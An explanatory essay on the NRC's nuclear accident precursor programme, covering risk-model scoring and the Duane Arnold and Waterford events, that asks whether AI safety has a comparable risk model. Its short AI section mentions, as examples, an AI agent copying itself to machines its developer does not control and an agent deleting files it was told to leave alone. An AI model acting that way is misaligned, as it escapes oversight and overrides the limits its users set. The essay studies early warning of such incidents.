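# Why nuclear precursor analysis needs a plant risk model, and whether AI has an equivalent

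## Precursors, core damage and the plant risk model

An accident precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a sequence that could end in a serious accident. Suppose a nuclear plant's backup generator fails its monthly test. Nobody is hurt and the plant keeps running, but it had one safeguard fewer than its operators believed for up to a month. A storm that cut the power lines during that time could have caused serious damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has studied such events since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) programme. Its analysts calculate a probability to measure how close an event brought the plant to destroying its fuel, and call the event a precursor only if that probability reaches a set threshold.

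Analysts calculate that probability by entering what happened into a risk model of the plant, a structured account of the paths from a hazard to a harm, with probabilities on the steps. People who work on AI safety also collect incidents and worrying test results, and want to know how close each one came to a disaster. To judge whether anything in AI could serve the same purpose as the plant model, we need to know what the plant model contains.

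### Why a reactor needs cooling after shutdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting atomic nuclei in a chain reaction. Control rods can stop the chain reaction, but the fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive and keep giving off heat. Operators cannot stop this decay heat. Touran (2011) puts it at 6 to 7 percent of full power immediately after shutdown and below 1 percent within a day, while the European Nuclear Society's *residual heat* entry gives about 5 percent for the first seconds. In a large plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1 percent is 30 megawatts, which the plant has to remove.

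The fuel sits inside thin metal tubes, called cladding, which keep radioactive material out of the cooling water. If the cooling stops, the water around the fuel boils off and the fuel rods become uncovered. Without heat removal, the core heats up until the fuel melts, as Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* describes.

Core damage is overheating severe enough to destroy the fuel. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a state of the fuel in which the radioactive material coming out of it could significantly affect public health if it escaped to the environment. Analysts have used different thresholds for when core damage begins. A 1990 NRC study used water level. In a pressurised-water reactor, which keeps its water liquid and makes steam in separate vessels called steam generators, core damage began when the water fell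 to the top of the fuel and no refilling was expected. In a boiling-water reactor, which makes steam in the reactor vessel, the threshold was two feet above the bottom of the fuel. Other studies used the temperature of the cladding or how far it had oxidised.

Core melt is a worse state than core damage, but some studies have treated them as one because little time separates them. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the fuel began to melt about 40 minutes after it was first uncovered. Siu and colleagues accept that the choice of definition can sometimes change a result, for instance when an analyst gives credit for pumps that come back late. But every definition describes widespread damage to the fuel, actual or imminent. Engineers can check for that damage with instruments at the time or by opening the vessel afterwards, and there is no dispute that Three Mile Island counts. Core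 damage therefore makes a good end state, the outcome at which a modelled sequence stops.

### One event tree and one fault tree

The plant model comes from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method that combines event trees, fault trees and failure data to estimate how often accidents occur. NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* reduces PRA to three questions: what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. An analyst begins with an initiating event, a disturbance such as a broken pipe that starts a possible accident sequence. The plant's safeguards against that event are the systems and operator actions that can stop the sequence before it reaches the fuel. An event tree is a diagram that traces the possible sequences from the initiating event, through the success or failure of each safeguard, to their end states.

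A pressurised-water reactor, for example, draws electricity for its pumps from the grid and can lose this outside power in a storm. According to NRC training material, the plant's electrical system then detects the drop in voltage, disconnects nonessential loads, starts the emergency diesel generators and reconnects the equipment that keeps the reactor stable. If the diesels fail to supply power, the plant is in a station blackout.

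One pump can still work during a blackout because it runs on steam. It pushes water into the steam generators, which keep removing decay heat from the core, according to Nuclear Engineering International. This gives the operators time, but they must restore power from the grid or a repaired diesel generator because the plant's emergency batteries run down during the blackout.

The tree therefore branches on whether the diesels work, whether the steam-driven pump works, and whether power returns in time. Suppose outside power fails 0.05 times a year, a figure from an example by Siu and colleagues. The other numbers are invented for illustration. The diesels fail together once in 1,000 demands, and the steam-driven pump fails once in 20. Power returns in time in 90% of cases if the pump is running, and in 50% if it is not.

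| Diesels | Steam-driven pump | Power back in time | End state | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | not needed | not needed | safe | about 0.05 |
| fail | works | yes | safe | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| fail | works | no | core damage | 4.75 × 10⁻⁶ |
| fail | fails | yes | safe | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| fail | fails | no | core damage | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ |

Each figure in the last column is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probabilities along that row. The two rows that end in core damage add up to 6 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or six in a million. Most of that total comes from the row in which the pump works, because the pump rarely fails and without power it only delays core damage.

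The two diesels may never have failed together at the plant, so its records may not provide the one-in-1,000 figure. The analyst therefore derives it from a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from the failure of a safeguard to the combinations of part failures and human errors that cause it. The top event is "neither diesel supplies power", which requires diesel A *and* diesel B to fail. Diesel A fails if it does not start, *or* starts and then trips, *or* is out of service for maintenance, *or* the breaker that connects it to the plant stays open. Diesel B can fail in the same ways. The analyst extends each branch until it reaches failures for which there are data.

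If each diesel is out of action on one demand in 50 and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in 2,500, or four in 10,000. Often the failures are not independent. A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components from a single shared cause. A glossary that the NRC issued in 2013 gives the example of bad fuel oil, which can stop both diesels from starting. If the chance of a shared failure is six in 10,000, the total chance of losing both diesels is ten in 10,000, which is the one in 1,000 used in the event tree. A third diesel supplied from the same tank would almost eliminate the independent part of that total but leave the larger, shared part unchanged.

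Both kinds of double failure have happened. In March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan off from the grid, and its diesels started as designed. About 45 minutes later, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Dark and Dangerous*, a tsunami came over the seawall and flooded the basement rooms where the generators stood. The group's *Nuclear Power(less) Plants* describes a more ordinary case, at a unit that lost outside power while one of its two diesels was out for maintenance. The other diesel started, but a faulty sensor in its cooling system shut it down. The sensor had malfunctioned 69 times since 1985. Workers needed 36 minutes to get the diesel running again, while the reactor's cooling water warmed from 90°F to 136°F.

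A full plant model repeats this exercise for every initiating event its builders can think of, and contains thousands of sequences. Adding up the frequencies of those that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency, the average number of times per year that a reactor of that design, run in that way, would suffer core damage. Siu and colleagues found recent estimates for operating US plants of between about 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). A frequency of 10⁻⁴ is an average of one accident every 10,000 years, not a regular interval, and is useful mainly for working out the chance of an accident over a shorter period.

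Analysts can extend the calculation beyond core damage to estimate how much radioactive material leaves the plant, and then how much illness and economic loss follows. The uncertainty grows at each stage, because the results depend first on how well the containment building holds up and then also on the wind. The ASP programme's scores refer to core damage, where the NRC considers the uncertainties relatively small.

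### How the precursor programme began

Engineers wanted such numbers long before they could produce them. In 1953 the statistics director at Hanford, a US site that made plutonium for weapons, proposed treating a reactor disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, examining each link, and combining the results. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that General Electric, which ran the site, concluded eight months later that it could not get realistic probabilities this way. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and it lacked people who understood both reactors and statistics.

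A 1957 government study described alarming consequences for a worst-case accident but had no method for estimating how likely one was. Fault trees, which aerospace engineers had used on the Minuteman missile, helped fill this gap after the nuclear industry adopted them in the 1960s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, launched a study by a team of more than 50 people, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The NRC published the final report in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, better known as WASH-1400. It was the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear power plants.

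The NRC asked an independent group, the Lewis Committee, to evaluate WASH-1400. The committee reported in 1978 that the study had understated the uncertainty in its numbers, but it wanted the method to be used more. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) quotes the committee's advice that significant sequences and precursors "be subjected to the kind of analysis contained in WASH-1400".

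On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped through it. The operators thought the valve was shut and cut back the emergency water supply, and much of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, the same kind of valve had lifted nine times and then stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the core was not damaged. The NRC now lists the Davis-Besse event among its significant precursors, but in 1977 it had no programme to identify such events.

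The ASP programme started in the summer of 1979. The NRC's accounts of its origin differ slightly. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* traces it to the Lewis Committee's report alone, while the 2024 description adds the special inquiry into Three Mile Island, although that inquiry did not report until January 1980. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, probably reconciles them best by saying that the committee made the recommendation and the accident made it urgent. He also thinks the timing was unfortunate, because everyone wanted to know how close other plants had already come to core damage, and broader aims, such as ranking types of precursor by how often they occur, were dropped.

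The first major report appeared in June 1982 and covered the years 1969 to 1979. Analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports from the plants and identified 169 precursors. Their models were crude by later standards. They used two sets of event trees, one for each reactor type, and each set had four initiating events, including loss of outside power.

### The search for early warnings in AI

People who study the dangers of AI use threat models, benchmarks and capability thresholds to think ahead. A threat model describes who or what could cause harm with an AI system, and by which steps. One might describe how a person with little training uses a chatbot to choose a pathogen, obtain it, grow it and release it. Another might describe how an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, copies itself to machines its developer does not control. A benchmark is a fixed set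 of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems by a measure such as the share of laboratory questions each answers correctly. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer commits to add safeguards or hold a system back. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published policies with such thresholds.

People want early warnings because the harms they fear most from AI, such as an engineered epidemic or the loss of control over a powerful system, have not happened. Nobody can estimate their frequency by counting past cases, and nobody wants to wait until there are cases to count. Developers also replace their systems within months, so a record of past harm is a limited guide to the system now in use. Smaller events do occur, such as an agent deleting files it was told to leave alone, a system under test giving out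 part of a dangerous recipe, or a jump in a biology benchmark score. Any of these might be a near miss or might be insignificant.

When a diesel generator fails at a nuclear plant, an analyst can find it in the plant's fault tree, follow the failure into the event tree, and work out how much closer to core damage it left the plant. There is no obvious equivalent for scoring an event such as an AI agent ignoring an instruction. Could a threat model, a suite of benchmarks, a theory of what these systems can do, or anything else in AI serve that purpose?

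## How an operating event is given a score

Federal rules require a plant's owner to file a licensee event report with the NRC for each event of certain kinds, including unplanned shutdowns and losses of safety equipment. The owner must file even if it doesn't think the event was dangerous, so the ASP programme does not rely on the owner to recognise a near miss. Reviewers discard most of these reports before anyone runs the plant model, so most never receive a score.

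### From event reports to candidates

Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, does the first screening for the NRC. Its reviewers keep a report if it describes the failure of a safety system, such as an emergency diesel, or an initiating event, such as a loss of outside power or a leak from the reactor's cooling system. They also keep reports of reactor trips, which are sudden shutdowns of the chain reaction, if something else went wrong at the same time. These criteria are qualitative, but reviewers also keep any event that the company's own PRA puts at 10⁻⁶ or more. The NRC lets them add other events that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. The process does not cover reports about security.

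In 2024 the screeners discarded 141 of 165 reports, according to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). NRC analysts examined the other 24.

An analyst can still dismiss an event quickly. At the Dresden plant, staff found an air pocket in the discharge pipe of an emergency cooling system. A later engineering study showed that the system would have worked, so the plant had not lost a safety function. At Hatch, electronic noise closed a steam valve and disabled the same kind of system for about four hours. The plant's operating rules allow it to run for 14 days without that system, so the analyst dismissed the event without calculating anything. In less obvious cases, the analyst does a short calculation with pessimistic assumptions. If that result falls below the threshold, a realistic one would too.

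ASP analysts can sometimes adopt a rating the NRC has already made. When inspectors find that a company's poor performance caused a fault, a separate programme, the Significance Determination Process, rates the fault by colour. Green means an increase in core damage probability below 10⁻⁶, white means 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, yellow means 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, and red means anything higher. Eight of the ten precursors of 2024 came from such findings, and the annual report gives no individual probability for them.

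The inspection programme rates each failing separately, however, and faults can overlap. If a diesel was unusable for the month before it failed a test, and the other diesel was out for planned maintenance for five days of that month, the plant had no working diesel for those five days. ASP analysts look for such overlaps in the plant's other reports, going back up to a year. They also have to avoid counting maintenance twice, because the plant model already includes an allowance for it. A typical allowance for a diesel's testing and maintenance is 1.48% of the time, or about 32 hours in three months. An overlap of 15 hours in three months is within that allowance and needs no special treatment, but an overlap of seven days in a 15-day period is well above it and has to be accounted for separately.

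This search can miss cases where one of several parallel sets of equipment fails and the others still work, because companies do not usually have to report them. Analysts try to find these cases through inspection reports and conversations with NRC regional staff, but they can still miss some.

Nine of the 24 events in 2024 were precursors. The tenth precursor that year came from an inspection finding about a fault for which the company had filed no report.

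### Two probabilities and a small invented plant

The calculation depends on whether an initiating event occurred. If one did, the analyst computes the conditional core damage probability (CCDP):

CCDP = P(core damage, given the initiating event and the failures that occurred)

If the plant kept running with a fault, the analyst computes the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP):

ΔCDP = P(core damage during time *T*, with the fault) − P(core damage during time *T*, without it)

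Here *T* is the exposure time, the period during which the faulty equipment could not have done its job. For a single type of initiating event that occurs λ times a year, with *T* in years, the second formula is approximately

ΔCDP ≈ λ × *T* × (CCDP with the fault − CCDP without it)

A full analysis adds up this quantity over all the initiating events in the model.

An invented plant has two diesels and a steam-driven pump. Each diesel fails with probability 0.04, and a shared cause disables both with probability 0.001. The pump fails with probability 0.1. Outside power fails 0.03 times a year, and when it does, it fails to return in time with probability 0.3. To keep the arithmetic short, this tree is simpler than the one in the previous section. Core damage occurs only if both diesels fail, the pump fails and power does not return in time.

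| Case | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Power lost, both diesels available | (0.04² + 0.001) × 0.1 × 0.3 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Power lost, one diesel out for maintenance | 0.04 × 0.1 × 0.3 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| One diesel out for 90 days, no loss of power | 0.03 × (90/365) × (1.2 × 10⁻³ − 7.8 × 10⁻⁵) | about 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Power lost, both diesels available, no pump in the tree | (0.04² + 0.001) × 0.3 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

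In the first case, even if the diesels started at once and ran perfectly, the analyst still multiplies by their failure probabilities. The calculation treats failures that occurred as certain, but it still counts the chance that equipment that worked could have failed. If analysts treated successes as certain too, every event that stopped short of core damage would score zero.

If one diesel is unavailable during a loss of power, the score is about fifteen times higher, because the plant then depends on a single diesel. If power is not lost, a missing diesel adds far less risk and the score is much lower. The diesel would have mattered only if the power had failed during those 90 days, and the chance of that was less than 1%.

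The last row describes the same storm as the first, with the same diesels and the same time without power. Its score is ten times higher only because the person who drew the tree left out the pump. A tree with two fully independent pumps of the same quality would give a score of 7.8 × 10⁻⁶. An analyst could not choose between these three scores by studying the storm more closely, because the right score depends on what equipment the plant has and how well it works.

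### The thresholds

A fault without an initiating event is a precursor if its ΔCDP is at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page calls a precursor "important" when its score reaches 10⁻⁴ and "significant" when it reaches 10⁻³. The agency reports significant precursors to Congress. The first case in the table is an ordinary precursor, and the second, with one diesel out for maintenance, is a significant one. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2021) notes that a score of 10⁻⁴ is higher than the core damage frequency that most plants' PRAs give for a whole year.

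The threshold for initiating events varies from plant to plant. Reactors sometimes trip for minor reasons, and at some plants even a trip in which all the safety equipment works can score above 10⁻⁶. To keep these trips off the list, the analyst calculates the CCDP of two reference events. In one, the plant loses its normal supply of water for making steam and cannot get it back. In the other, it permanently loses the condenser, which turns used steam back into water. If the higher CCDP is above 10⁻⁶, it becomes that plant's threshold. When a plant trips while it also has a fault, the analyst calculates both the CCDP and the ΔCDP and uses the higher one.

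The NRC also limits the exposure time to one year, according to the slides for its *Public Meeting to Share Risk Insights* (2021), so a fault that lasted ten years receives the same score as an identical one that lasted one year. Of 70 precursors between 2011 and 2020 that involved only a fault, Hunter found 16 in which the fault had existed for ten years or more. Seven of those faults dated from the plant's construction.

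### The detailed analysis

An event that passes the earlier stages gets a detailed analysis with the plant's Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model, the NRC's PRA of that plant. The analyst first works out what happened and what state the equipment was in, then compares this with the model. The model often lacks something that mattered during the event, such as a valve the crew used, and the analyst adds it.

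The analyst first assumes that the crew does not recover from the most important failures, then considers whether the crew could have repaired the equipment or done its job in some other way. The NRC allows credit only for equipment that was in place at the time, with written procedures, trained operators and enough time to use it. The analyst must also consider whether using it would have taken people away from another repair. The analyst then examines the sequences that contribute most to the result, corrects any errors in their logic, and recalculates. The analyst also runs sensitivity cases on key assumptions, changing one assumption at a time.

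A second analyst and the branch chief review every evaluation, including the short ones. If the result is above the threshold, the division's managers review it too, and the company then has 30 days to comment. Until 2024 the NRC sent companies only the analyses that scored 10⁻⁴ or more. Companies can repeat the calculation with the SPAR model of their plant, but the NRC usually wants supporting documents before it changes an assumption.

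### The windstorm at Duane Arnold

Duane Arnold was a single boiling-water reactor near Cedar Rapids, Iowa. Its owner, NextEra, had planned to close it at the end of October 2020. On 10 August a derecho, a long-lived windstorm that travels with a band of thunderstorms, passed over the plant. *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (Hunter, 2021) reports winds of more than 80 miles per hour for over 20 minutes, with peaks above 100.

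At 12:35 a grid disturbance started both emergency diesels, but they supplied no power because outside power was still available. By 12:49 the storm had damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources. The reactor tripped and all the control rods went in. The diesels, which were already running, immediately began powering the safety equipment, and a steam-driven pump maintained the water level in the reactor.

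About ten hours after the storm, debris in the river water began to block the strainers that protect the diesels' cooling system. The strainer for diesel B clogged, and the flow of cooling water to that diesel fell from 1,100 to 800 gallons a minute. Operators opened a bypass within 15 minutes, and the diesel kept running without trouble. The strainer for diesel A also began to clog, and the pressure difference across it reached 11 pounds per square inch. At 15 pounds per square inch, operators would have had to bypass it too.

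The reactor reached cold shutdown at 02:30 the next morning, according to NextEra's presentation, *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power Due to Derecho* (2021). The first power line came back at 11:26. By 13:34 both of the plant's safety circuits were back on outside power, about 25 hours after losing it.

The wind had knocked down the cooling towers, which the plant did not need for a safe shutdown, and made a small tear in the wall of the reactor building. NRC inspectors identified no violation of more than minor significance and found that the crew had followed the right procedures. NextEra concluded in its presentation that the plant "operated as designed". Hunter nevertheless calculated a CCDP of 8 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 1,250. No event since 2012 had scored above 10⁻⁴.

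#### How the analyst reached the score

Hunter set the probability of a weather-related loss of outside power to 1 and the probability of every other initiating event to zero. He entered the clogged strainer as a failure and the plant's diesel-driven fire pump as out for maintenance, although the crew could have brought the pump back within an hour. Because the first power line took almost 23 hours to return, he set the probability that power would still be out to 1 at 30 minutes and at each of the model's later checkpoints up to 12 hours. In the invented plant, this would replace the 0.3 for "power not restored" with 1. The two diesels had worked, so they kept their ordinary failure probabilities.

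Hunter also changed the SPAR model in about a dozen places. The most important changes concerned FLEX, the portable pumps and generators that the NRC required plants to acquire after Fukushima. He switched on the part of the model that gives credit for this equipment. The model used the same reliability for FLEX equipment as for permanently installed machines, but early industry data suggested that portable diesels were three to ten times as likely to fail to start. As a compromise, he set the FLEX failure rates at three times those of the permanent equipment.

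Hunter made several other changes that gave the plant more ways to avoid core damage in the model. The original model did not include the strainer bypass that the operators had used that night, so he added it, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that they would fail to open it in time. He added an extra diesel that could charge the plant's batteries, and the fire pump as another source of water for the reactor. He removed a rule that counted any blackout longer than 72 hours as core damage, because he could find no clear technical basis for it.

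Some changes raised the estimated risk. Hunter assigned a higher chance to a single cause blocking both strainers, because debris had affected both during the event. He removed the credit for repairing a failed diesel during a long blackout, reasoning that the crew would be busy setting up the portable equipment. He also added a 2% chance that the operators would let the water level rise too far and flood the steam-driven pumps.

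The leading sequence, in which both diesels and both of the plant's steam-driven pumping systems fail and nobody restores power within 30 minutes, accounts for about 35% of the score. In the next three sequences, the diesels also fail and one steam-driven system works, but something goes wrong later, such as the operators failing to vent the containment building or the portable generators not working. These four sequences make up two-thirds of the score. Smaller contributions come from sequences in which at least one diesel works but other cooling equipment fails.

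NRC's *Information Notice 2021-03* (2021) attributes the high score to the plant's design. Duane Arnold had only two safety diesel generators and no neighbouring reactor that could supply it with power. A week earlier, Brunswick 1 in North Carolina had also lost outside power, during Hurricane Isaias, and that event scored 2 × 10⁻⁵, forty times lower.

#### How far the score depends on the assumptions

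Hunter recalculated the score with different assumptions.

| Assumption changed | CCDP |
|---|---|
| None (best estimate) | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| No credit for portable equipment | 7.8 × 10⁻³ |
| No credit for it when only the larger steam-driven system works | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Portable equipment fails 2 times as often as permanent equipment | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Portable equipment fails 5 times as often | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
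| Portable equipment fails 10 times as often | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Crew errors with portable equipment 5 times as likely | 1.9 × 10⁻³ |
| Crew errors with portable equipment one-fifth as likely | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Power must return within 72 hours | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Diesel B twice as likely to stop while running | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Credit for repairing a diesel in a long blackout | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |

Without the portable equipment, the score would have been about ten times higher. The other cases range from 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.9 × 10⁻³, roughly a factor of three. Hunter separately estimated the uncertainty from the failure data and obtained a 90% range of 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³. The order of magnitude therefore looks fairly stable, as long as the credit given to the portable equipment is justified. However, each case in the table changes only one assumption, and two unfavourable changes together could push the score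 higher.

The label is much less stable. Six of the ten alternative cases score above 10⁻³, which would have made the storm a significant precursor, the first since 2002. The NRC's own draft had put the score at 1 × 10⁻³, exactly at the threshold. NextEra pointed out that the draft counted outside power as restored only when it reached the safety circuits, 25 hours after the loss. The power line had been available after 22.6 hours, but the crew took the extra time to make a careful transfer because the diesels were running well. The model has a checkpoint at 24 hours. Once Hunter agreed that power could have been back by then, the score fell to 8 × 10⁻⁴ and the event was no longer significant. The correction was reasonable, but the change in score is well within the uncertainty.

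NextEra had less success with its other comments. It argued that the SPAR models overestimate how often diesels stop while running, and cited an industry review that put the rate at 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Idaho National Laboratory recalculated the rate from 2010 to 2019 data and got 1.32 × 10⁻³, only 13% below Hunter's 1.52 × 10⁻³, so he kept his figure. Over a 24-hour run, it gives a failure probability of nearly 4%, close to that of the invented plant's diesels. NextEra also objected that the model treats a diesel that stops after many hours as if it had stopped at the start, which gives the crew less time to set up portable equipment. The NRC agreed that this was pessimistic, but replied that treating it properly would require a PRA that follows events through time, which was beyond the scope of the analysis.

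The Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group, which had worked on the reliability data, made similar points at a public meeting in May 2021. It asked for realistic diesel failure rates, newer methods for estimating human error, and attention to when power could have returned as well as when it did (PWROG, 2021).

Critics of the industry think the score was too low. Lyman (2021) wrote in *Fukushima 10 years later* that the NRC assumed a nearly 90% chance that the crew could have saved the plant after a blackout. He considered this optimistic because workers at Fukushima had failed at three reactors. Those workers, however, faced a flooded site and lacked the equipment that regulators later required. Still, Lyman doubts the assumption that matters most, and the evidence for that assumption is thin. The SPAR model's probabilities for human error with portable equipment were placeholders that its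 developers had judged reasonable, and Hunter kept them without a detailed study.

Lyman and the NRC also disagree about the damage. Lyman wrote that the storm damaged one of the two buildings housing the portable equipment and made the equipment inside unusable. The NRC says that the building had minor damage and the equipment remained available. *Duane Arnold Derecho* (Leech, 2022), an NRC presentation, also reports that the equipment in the damaged building still worked. Unless the NRC is wrong about this, Hunter was right to give credit for the equipment.

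Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research centre, said in Inside Climate News' *Google Data Centers Will Bring Nuclear Power Back To Tornado Country* that much more would have had to go wrong before the plant released radiation. He considered what happened one of the most significant safety events in US nuclear history, but not significantly dangerous to the public. Both can be true because the score covers only the risk of core damage, and a release would also have required the containment to fail.

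#### The same storm at other plants

The NRC used its models to estimate what a similar storm would do elsewhere. Its analysts assumed that each of eight sample plants lost outside power for at least 24 hours and had debris in its cooling water, and they tried different probabilities that the strainers would clog. The results varied widely with plant design. According to the NRC, portable equipment reduced the risk by a factor of 1.5 to 11.5. None of the estimated risks was high enough for the agency to consider immediate action such as a shutdown order.

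The three features that helped most were a way to bypass a clogged strainer, another source of cooling water for the diesels, and additional diesels that do not need the same cooling water. The additional diesels protect against common-cause failure. NextEra now plans to reopen Duane Arnold in 2029 to supply Google with power, and Inside Climate News reports that the company is considering a third diesel for the plant.

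### The transformer fire at Waterford

On 21 March 2024 a main transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire, and the reactor tripped. The fire badly damaged a second transformer and cut off outside power to half of the plant's safety equipment, so an emergency diesel generator had to power that half. The valves that control the water supply to the steam generators switched to manual and did not respond to the trip. Too much water flowed in, the reactor cooled too quickly, and its pressure fell far enough to trigger the signal for emergency injection. The pressure recovered before the pumps injected any water. The plant's fire brigade put out the fire in 41 minutes.

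Hunter gives a CCDP of 6 × 10⁻⁶ for this event. Waterford's threshold for initiating events is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the fire was not a precursor. The score was low because half of the safety equipment still had outside power and the diesel for the other half had started. The Duane Arnold event was less dramatic but scored more than a hundred times higher, because for most of that day the plant depended on two diesels whose cooling water was filling with debris.

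The plant-specific threshold also affected the outcome. Duane Arnold's was 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of Waterford's, so an event with a score of 6 × 10⁻⁶ would have counted as a precursor there. Waterford's threshold is higher because an ordinary loss of feedwater or of the condenser is already riskier at that plant. An event at Waterford therefore has to score higher to count as a precursor, even though the same probability of core damage is no less serious for the people who live nearby.

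This allowance does not apply to faults without an initiating event. In October 2024 one of Waterford's diesel generators failed during a 24-hour test. There was no fire and the reactor did not trip, but the exposure time was 94 days. Inspectors provisionally rated the fault above green, which put it at 10⁻⁶ or more, and it went on the year's list of precursors.

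## What the risk model contributes to the score

Nobody could have read the hundredfold difference in score between the Duane Arnold storm and the Waterford fire off the two event reports. Analysts needed the plant models to find it. Written out, a score is

score = P(core damage, given what happened, according to model *M*)

A different *M* can give the same event a different score, as happened when the pump was left out of the invented plant's tree. The dependence claim is that, even with a complete record of an event, an analyst needs an account of what else could have gone wrong, and how likely it was, to determine how close the plant came to core damage.

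"Precursor analysis needs a risk model" could also mean, more broadly, that without a model people would not notice precursors, or that they would notice them but could not rank them. The claim about probabilities is close to true by definition, because the probability comes from the model. The claims about noticing and ranking need evidence, and they matter more to a field like AI, which has no plant model to start from.

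### What analysts get from the model

NRC analysts get six things from a plant model: a fixed end state, a rule for which events count, a ranking of events by how close they came to that end state, a common unit, a way to add events up, and a list of the safeguards that remained.

Because the end state is core damage, an event is scored only for its effect on the chance of core damage. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004) describes a steam pipe that broke at the Millstone 2 plant in the mid-1990s while the workers were at lunch. That was a near miss for the workers, but an ASP analyst would score it only for its effect on cooling the core. Containment faults are not scored for the same reason. According to Sattison, analysts in 1987 identified events in which the containment had lost its function, and others that they considered serious but had not modelled, but they did not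 call any of these events precursors. Babst, Gänssmantel and Wielenberg, in *Lessons learned on probabilistic methodology for precursor analyses* (2016), describe the same gap in Germany, where their organisation, GRS, analyses precursors for the federal regulator. They want the German classification to cover containment faults too.

The end state also helps analysts decide which events count as precursors. The NRC's first precursor report defined precursors only in words, and a reviewer could apply that definition to almost any failed safety pump. Analysts first used a numerical cut-off for the events of 1987. Of the 63 precursors they had identified, only the 33 that scored at least 10⁻⁶ went into the main part of the report on that year.

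Scores rank events, and they can differ by many orders of magnitude. In 1985, another year with 63 precursors, the highest score was about 10⁻² and three were below 10⁻⁹. According to the model, the worst event of the year was at least ten million times as likely to end in core damage as any of those three.

The risk model lets the NRC score very different events on the same scale. At Shearon Harris in 1991, staff found valve and drain-line failures that had lasted a whole refuelling cycle and would have diverted much of the emergency cooling water away from the reactor. At Wolf Creek in 1994, with the reactor shut down, operators did two jobs at the same time, which the rules did not allow, and 9,200 gallons of the reactor's cooling water drained into a storage tank before they closed a valve. At Catawba 2 in 1996, a transformer fault cut off outside power while one diesel generator was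 unavailable. The NRC scores the three events at 6 × 10⁻³, 3 × 10⁻³ and 2 × 10⁻³. Without the model, an experienced engineer might have ranked them differently or declined to compare them.

The unit is common only within one programme, so the same fault could score differently at identical plants in Germany and the United States. German analysts calculate the probability of a "hazard state", from which the core will be damaged unless the crew succeeds with emergency measures that do not start automatically. Their scores therefore leave out some actions for which a US analyst would give credit. German analysts also count a fault's risk over its whole duration, while the NRC stops at one year.

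Because the probabilities are small, analysts can add them. Ten events at 10⁻⁴ carry about the same total risk as one at 10⁻³. The NRC publishes such a total, the ASP index, which gives the average risk per plant from precursors in each year. Unlike the individual scores, the index covers the full duration of long-lasting faults. Hunter's report for 2024 lists 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. Two of them, less than 3% of the count, carried about 65% of the total risk. Both were losses of outside power, and one was the Duane Arnold storm. The other 72 contributed about half a percent each on average.

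The index shows no statistically significant trend over that decade. For fiscal year 2025, the NRC told Congress that no event at a commercial nuclear plant met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence". Those criteria cover significant precursors, so there were presumably none that year.

A total is no more certain than its largest terms, and the 90% range for Duane Arnold alone spans a factor of 20. Totals from different periods are also hard to compare. Sattison warns against reading long-run trends in risk from the ASP reports, because the models and the selection rules kept changing. For the 1992 events in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors To Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1993), for example, analysts asked plant owners for comments and gave credit for recently added equipment that the models lacked. The events scored somewhat lower than they would have under the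 old method.

The model also shows what kept an event from leading to core damage. The highest-scoring event of 1985 happened at Davis-Besse. The plant lost its main water supply to the steam generators, operators mistakenly shut off the emergency supply as well, and a relief valve failed to close properly, as one had at the plant eight years earlier. The crew closed the backup valves, restored the emergency supply by hand and used a high-pressure injection pump. An event report can describe all of that. With a plant model, an analyst can also list the sequences in which those actions fail, including some that involve equipment nobody needed that day, and see how much each adds to the score.

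### Events that did not fit the models

If scoring depends on the model, events that the model cannot represent should go unscored, and for years many did. From 1988, the ASP reports separately listed events that analysts considered potentially significant but impractical to analyse. Sattison gives counts of the listed events.

| Year | Precursors | Potentially significant but impractical to analyse |
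|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 32 | 28 |
| 1989 | 30 | 27 |
| 1990 | 28 | 53 |
| 1991 | 29 | 45 |
| 1992 | 27 | 51 |
| 1993 | 16 | 19 |
| 1994 | 9 | 12 |
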